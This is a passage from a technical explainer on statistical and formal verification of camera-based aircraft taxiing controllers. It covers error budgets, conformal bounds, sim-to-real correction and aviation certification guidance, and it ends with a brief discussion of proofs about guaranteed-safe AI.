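The shares of badly matched images also add together. Suppose 1% of camera images lie more than 0.7 from their simulator versions, and 0.1% of those simulator versions lie more than 0.4 from every generated image for the position. Then at most 1.1% of camera images lie more than 1.1 from every generated image for the position. This bound requires the simulator images to show positions and weather in the same proportions as real operations.

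Camera images are scarce, so their number usually determines the total bound on the uncovered share. With 300 independent pairs of camera and simulator images and no misses, the uncovered share could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, even if the generator matched the simulator perfectly. Engineers could get the same limit without a simulator by searching for a generated match to each of the 300 camera images. The simulator becomes useful when they retrain the generator, because they can test the new generator on fresh simulator images and reuse the comparison between simulator and camera images, which did not involve the generator.

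Research on how vehicles and robots move also adds up failure probabilities. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the simulation gap in each component of the state, across the state space, with probability at least 1 − β₁ − β₂. If a state has four components and each bound fails with probability at most 1%, all four hold with probability at least 96%.

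*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) allows for the simulator gap by setting a stricter limit on unsafe behaviour in simulation than in reality. The guaranteed safety margin in reality is the difference between the two limits, minus the simulator gap and an allowance for unsafe behaviour beyond a time horizon. With a real limit of 10, a simulated limit of 6, a gap of 3 and an allowance of 0.5, the margin is at least 0.5. With a gap of 5, the formula gives −1.5, so it guarantees no margin. A smaller guaranteed margin raises the paper's upper bound on how much real test data engineers will need.

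### From single images to whole runs

At 5 metres per second, the 200-metre stretch of runway in the taxiing study takes 40 seconds. A controller that uses ten images per second receives 400 images in that time. Suppose that 0.1% of all the images in its runs are uncovered. How many runs contain at least one such image depends on how they cluster:

| Pattern of uncovered images | Runs with at least one |
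|---|---|
| They fill entire runs | 0.1% |
| They occur independently | 33% |
| No run contains more than one | 40% |

Without knowing the pattern, engineers can claim only the last figure, which is the rate per image multiplied by the number of images.

Even that limit fails if the test images come from runs that the controller didn't steer. Suppose human pilots always stay within 2 metres of the centreline, and the network misreads every image taken farther out. A test on the pilots' images finds no errors. But the controller corrects more slowly than the pilots and drifts past 2 metres in 2% of its runs. Each wrong command from there can take the aircraft farther away, so up to 2% of runs may end off the runway.

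Small errors also accumulate over the steps of a proof. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* notes that with the method of Katz and colleagues, the provably safe area is smaller when the controller acts more than once a second, although more frequent control normally improves steering. The area shrinks because the verifier adds approximation error at every step. A margin for generator error would accumulate in the same way.

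### A combined error budget

An error budget is easiest to build with the run as its unit. Suppose the team records 3,000 independent runs, all steered by this controller in the conditions it will face. In every run, each image lies within the proof's margin of an image generated for the recorded position. The team then surveys 600 of these runs, chosen at random, and finds no position error larger than the proof allows. The exact binomial test, applied to each result at 97.5% confidence, gives these limits:

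| Why a run may fall outside the proof | Runs checked | Failures | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image has no close match at the recorded position | 3,000 | 0 | 0.123% |
| A recorded position is wrong | 600 | 0 | 0.613% |
| Either | | | 0.736% |

If the proof is correct and the aircraft obeys the equations of motion, at most 0.736% of future runs leave the runway. Each of the two limits has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so both hold with at least 95% confidence. The remaining 5% is the chance that the recorded runs were unusually favourable. It does not belong in the table's last column because it is not a share of future runs, as the 0.736% is.

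The addition relies on the union bound, which says that the probability of A or B is at most P(A) + P(B). The two failures need not be independent. If they often occur together, the sum overestimates the total but is still a valid upper bound. However, both terms must be shares of the same population. A rate of 0.1% per image must be converted to 40% per run before it can be added to another rate per run. The failing share δ from a share certificate also needs a transfer bound before it can be included in the table.

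Targets for separate scenarios need the same care. In Denney and Pai's example, 10% of taxi operations take place on a wet runway at dusk, and they set the indicator for this scenario at one excursion per 100,000 operations. At that rate, this scenario alone would produce one excursion per million operations overall, which is the entire target. They say that the target must first be divided among scenarios, but their figure leaves nothing for the others.

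The 0.736% in the table is about 7,400 times the target of one in a million. Showing by testing alone that the system meets the target would take about three million runs without a failure. Otherwise, the barriers must fail in no more than one in 7,400 of the runs that fall outside the proof. A low failure rate in ordinary runs is not enough to show this, because glare that causes errors in the controller may also cause errors in a monitor that uses the same camera.

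Instruments that do not depend on the camera help with this. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a vision-based landing system that checks its network's output for geometric consistency and compares it with readings from a radio landing aid and from satellite and inertial navigation.

### Conformal bounds on the mismatch

Engineers can also measure the mismatch and choose a margin to fit it. Conformal prediction does this with very few assumptions. Engineers give each of N past runs a score, such as its largest error, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The bound is the score at rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean round up. If a new run is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the runs is equally likely, its score exceeds the bound with probability at most α. With 60 runs and α = 0.05,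 the bound is the 58th smallest score.

Scoring each run as a whole avoids the problem of dependent images, because the images within a run can then be related in any way. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, point out that separate bounds for T time steps each require a failure probability of α/T to keep the overall failure probability at α. For 90 steps and an overall failure probability of 5%, finite separate bounds require at least 1,799 runs, compared with 19 for a whole-run score.

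Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, use such a bound to verify image-based controllers that are too large to verify directly. They train small networks to imitate the large controller, using the physical state as input instead of an image. A verifier computes every state the system could reach under the small networks. They then run both controllers from the same starting states and compute a conformal bound on the difference between their paths, or between their commands. Widening the verifier's result by this bound makes it apply to the large controller.

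They tested the method on three simulated control tasks, with α = 0.05 and 60 runs for each region of starting states. The table gives the share of truly safe starting regions that each method managed to verify:

| Task | Bound on paths | Bound on commands | Conformal prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 79.4% | 40.5% | 65.6% |
| Car climbing a hill | 72.1% | 26.6% | 46.9% |
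| Pole balanced on a cart | 74.5% | 72.4% | 67.0% |

In every case, at least 97.9% of the regions that a method verified were safe in simulation.

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues claim more in their theorem than their conformal bound supports. They state that the widened set contains every path from the starting region with probability 1 − α, but the bound covers only a randomly drawn start, and up to 5% of starts may diverge by more than the bound. The 95% coverage is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 60 calibration runs, there is about a 5% chance that the bound holds for fewer than 90% of new runs. They acknowledge that sampling weakens the exhaustive guarantee of formal verification.

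In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) bound the perception error instead. In their version of the hill-climbing task, a network estimates the car's position from a blurred image. Its errors are much larger at some positions than at others, so they divide the track into M regions and give each its own error bound, with failure probability α/M. A verifier then computes the positions the car could reach with errors within these bounds. The car stays within the computed set for the whole run with probability at least 95%.

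With seven regions, the largest set width over 90 steps was 0.115, on a track of length 1.8. It was 0.225 with bounds that varied by time step, and 0.939 with a single bound for the whole track.

The network was trained on changes in contrast but not on blur. The guarantee still held because the calibration runs contained the same blur as the test runs. If the blur had appeared only after calibration, the guarantee would no longer have applied.

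In the later paper by Geng, Waite and colleagues, the regions can have different failure probabilities, provided these add up to α. In the same task, the widths of the computed sets over 90 steps added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best time-based method, but the verification took 256 hours instead of 48. Unequal probabilities made little difference, and equal ones gave the smallest total width. Of 2,000 test runs, 95.2% stayed within the error bounds.

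The hill-climbing experiments took place in simulation, and Waite and colleagues leave the move from simulated or laboratory systems to deployed systems for future work.

The same approach could repair a latent-space proof about steering. For each recorded real run, engineers would find the largest amount by which a steering command fell outside the range proved for the aircraft's true position. A conformal bound on these amounts gives a margin η. They would widen every proved range by η and recompute where the aircraft can go. If the aircraft still cannot leave the runway, a new run stays on the runway with probability at least 1 − α. For α = 10⁻⁶, this requires at least 999,999 recorded runs.

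### Correcting simulated runs with real ones

When real runs are expensive, a few of them can correct the average result of many simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a robot n times in reality and repeat each of these runs in a simulator. They also simulate N further runs. In the simpler version of their method, the estimate of real performance is

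mean simulated score over the N runs + mean of (real score − simulated score) over the n pairs.

Suppose the robot succeeds in 78% of the additional simulated runs, and in the paired runs it succeeds 70% of the time in reality and 80% in simulation. Simulation overstates success by 10 percentage points in the paired runs, so the estimated real success rate is 78% − 10% = 68%. The method also gives a confidence interval that contains the true mean with a chosen probability, for any number of runs.

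In one experiment, a robot arm trained to pick up a tomato had to pick up other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 more in simulation, the average 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. The method used over 25% fewer real trials than would have been needed to get an equally narrow interval without simulation. For a second robot controller, it used over 20% fewer.

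For a set of easier starting positions, simulated and real results were almost unrelated (correlation about −0.05), and no version of the method improved on real trials alone. Simulation helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do.

The guarantee assumes that the real and simulated runs sample the same range of situations. The real set had about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchenware, while the additional simulated objects came from a separate online collection. Badithela and colleagues removed simulated objects with no counterpart in the real set, but this does not make the two sets samples from the same distribution.

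For taxiing, the method could estimate the average distance from the centreline, but it would help less with rare excursions. If 300 paired runs contain no excursion in reality or simulation, the correction is zero, but the real excursion rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. More simulated runs would not reduce that uncertainty.

### Aviation guidance

Aviation sets much stricter targets than any of these experiments could demonstrate. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) cites a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour for large transport aircraft. It would take about three billion failure-free hours to support that figure by testing alone at 95% confidence. The paper argues that evaluation on held-out data, though common for neural networks, cannot be enough for an assurance case.

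The European aviation regulator, EASA, gives guidance on machine learning in Issue 2 of its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper*. The guidance covers Level 1 applications, which enhance human capabilities, and Level 2 applications. It centres on learning assurance, which extends the usual software assurance process to components that learn from data. According to the landing-system paper, it also lists the network's input, output, and internal representation of the situation as things to monitor in operation.

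A certified gate monitors the input, and a comparison with satellite navigation monitors the output. To monitor the internal representation, the landing-system paper proposes mechanistic interpretability, which studies what a network's internal activity represents. A latent-space proof can contribute to the evidence gathered before deployment, but it does not monitor anything once the aircraft is in service. If the proof is used, the generator becomes part of the evidence too, so assessors would need to know what data the generator learned from and how its coverage was tested.

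### Is a proof about a model worth having?

Researchers disagree about the value of a proof that depends on a learned model of the world. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* concedes that the guarantee is only as good as the generative network, but argues that the method is still useful. If verification fails, the counterexample shows whether the classifier or the generator is at fault, and either finding helps engineers improve the system. If verification succeeds, the classifier is known to be robust on a large class of inputs.

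Geng, Baldauf and colleagues object that such methods cannot guarantee a GAN's accuracy or its relation to reality, so the result depends on a major assumption about both. Waite and colleagues also regard the real-world validity of learned image models as an open question.

Since counterexamples cannot reveal images that the generator leaves out, the defence is convincing only when engineers also test coverage on real data.

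The critics' methods rely on models too. Both conformal approaches assume that the equations of motion are known and that future runs resemble the calibration runs. Ice on the runway could violate the first assumption, and flying to a new airport could violate the second. But these methods have the advantage of measuring the perception or controller error instead of assuming that a generator reproduces it.

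The same dispute arises on a larger scale over guaranteed-safe AI, a proposal to prove that an AI system's actions are safe relative to a mathematical model of the world. Proponents accept this limit, and critics reply that the guarantee then depends entirely on how accurate the model is. One argument for such proofs is that people can inspect, test and correct an explicit model.

A model of a taxiing aircraft is relatively easy to check, because the aircraft's state has few variables, its motion is well understood, and engineers can record many runs. A model that had to predict how people respond to an AI system's advice would be much harder to check. A system that searches for actions that are safe according to the model may also find actions for which the model is wrong, just as a latent search finds the rare images that a classifier gets wrong. The value of the proof then depends on whether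 anyone can measure the model's errors for the actions the system will choose.
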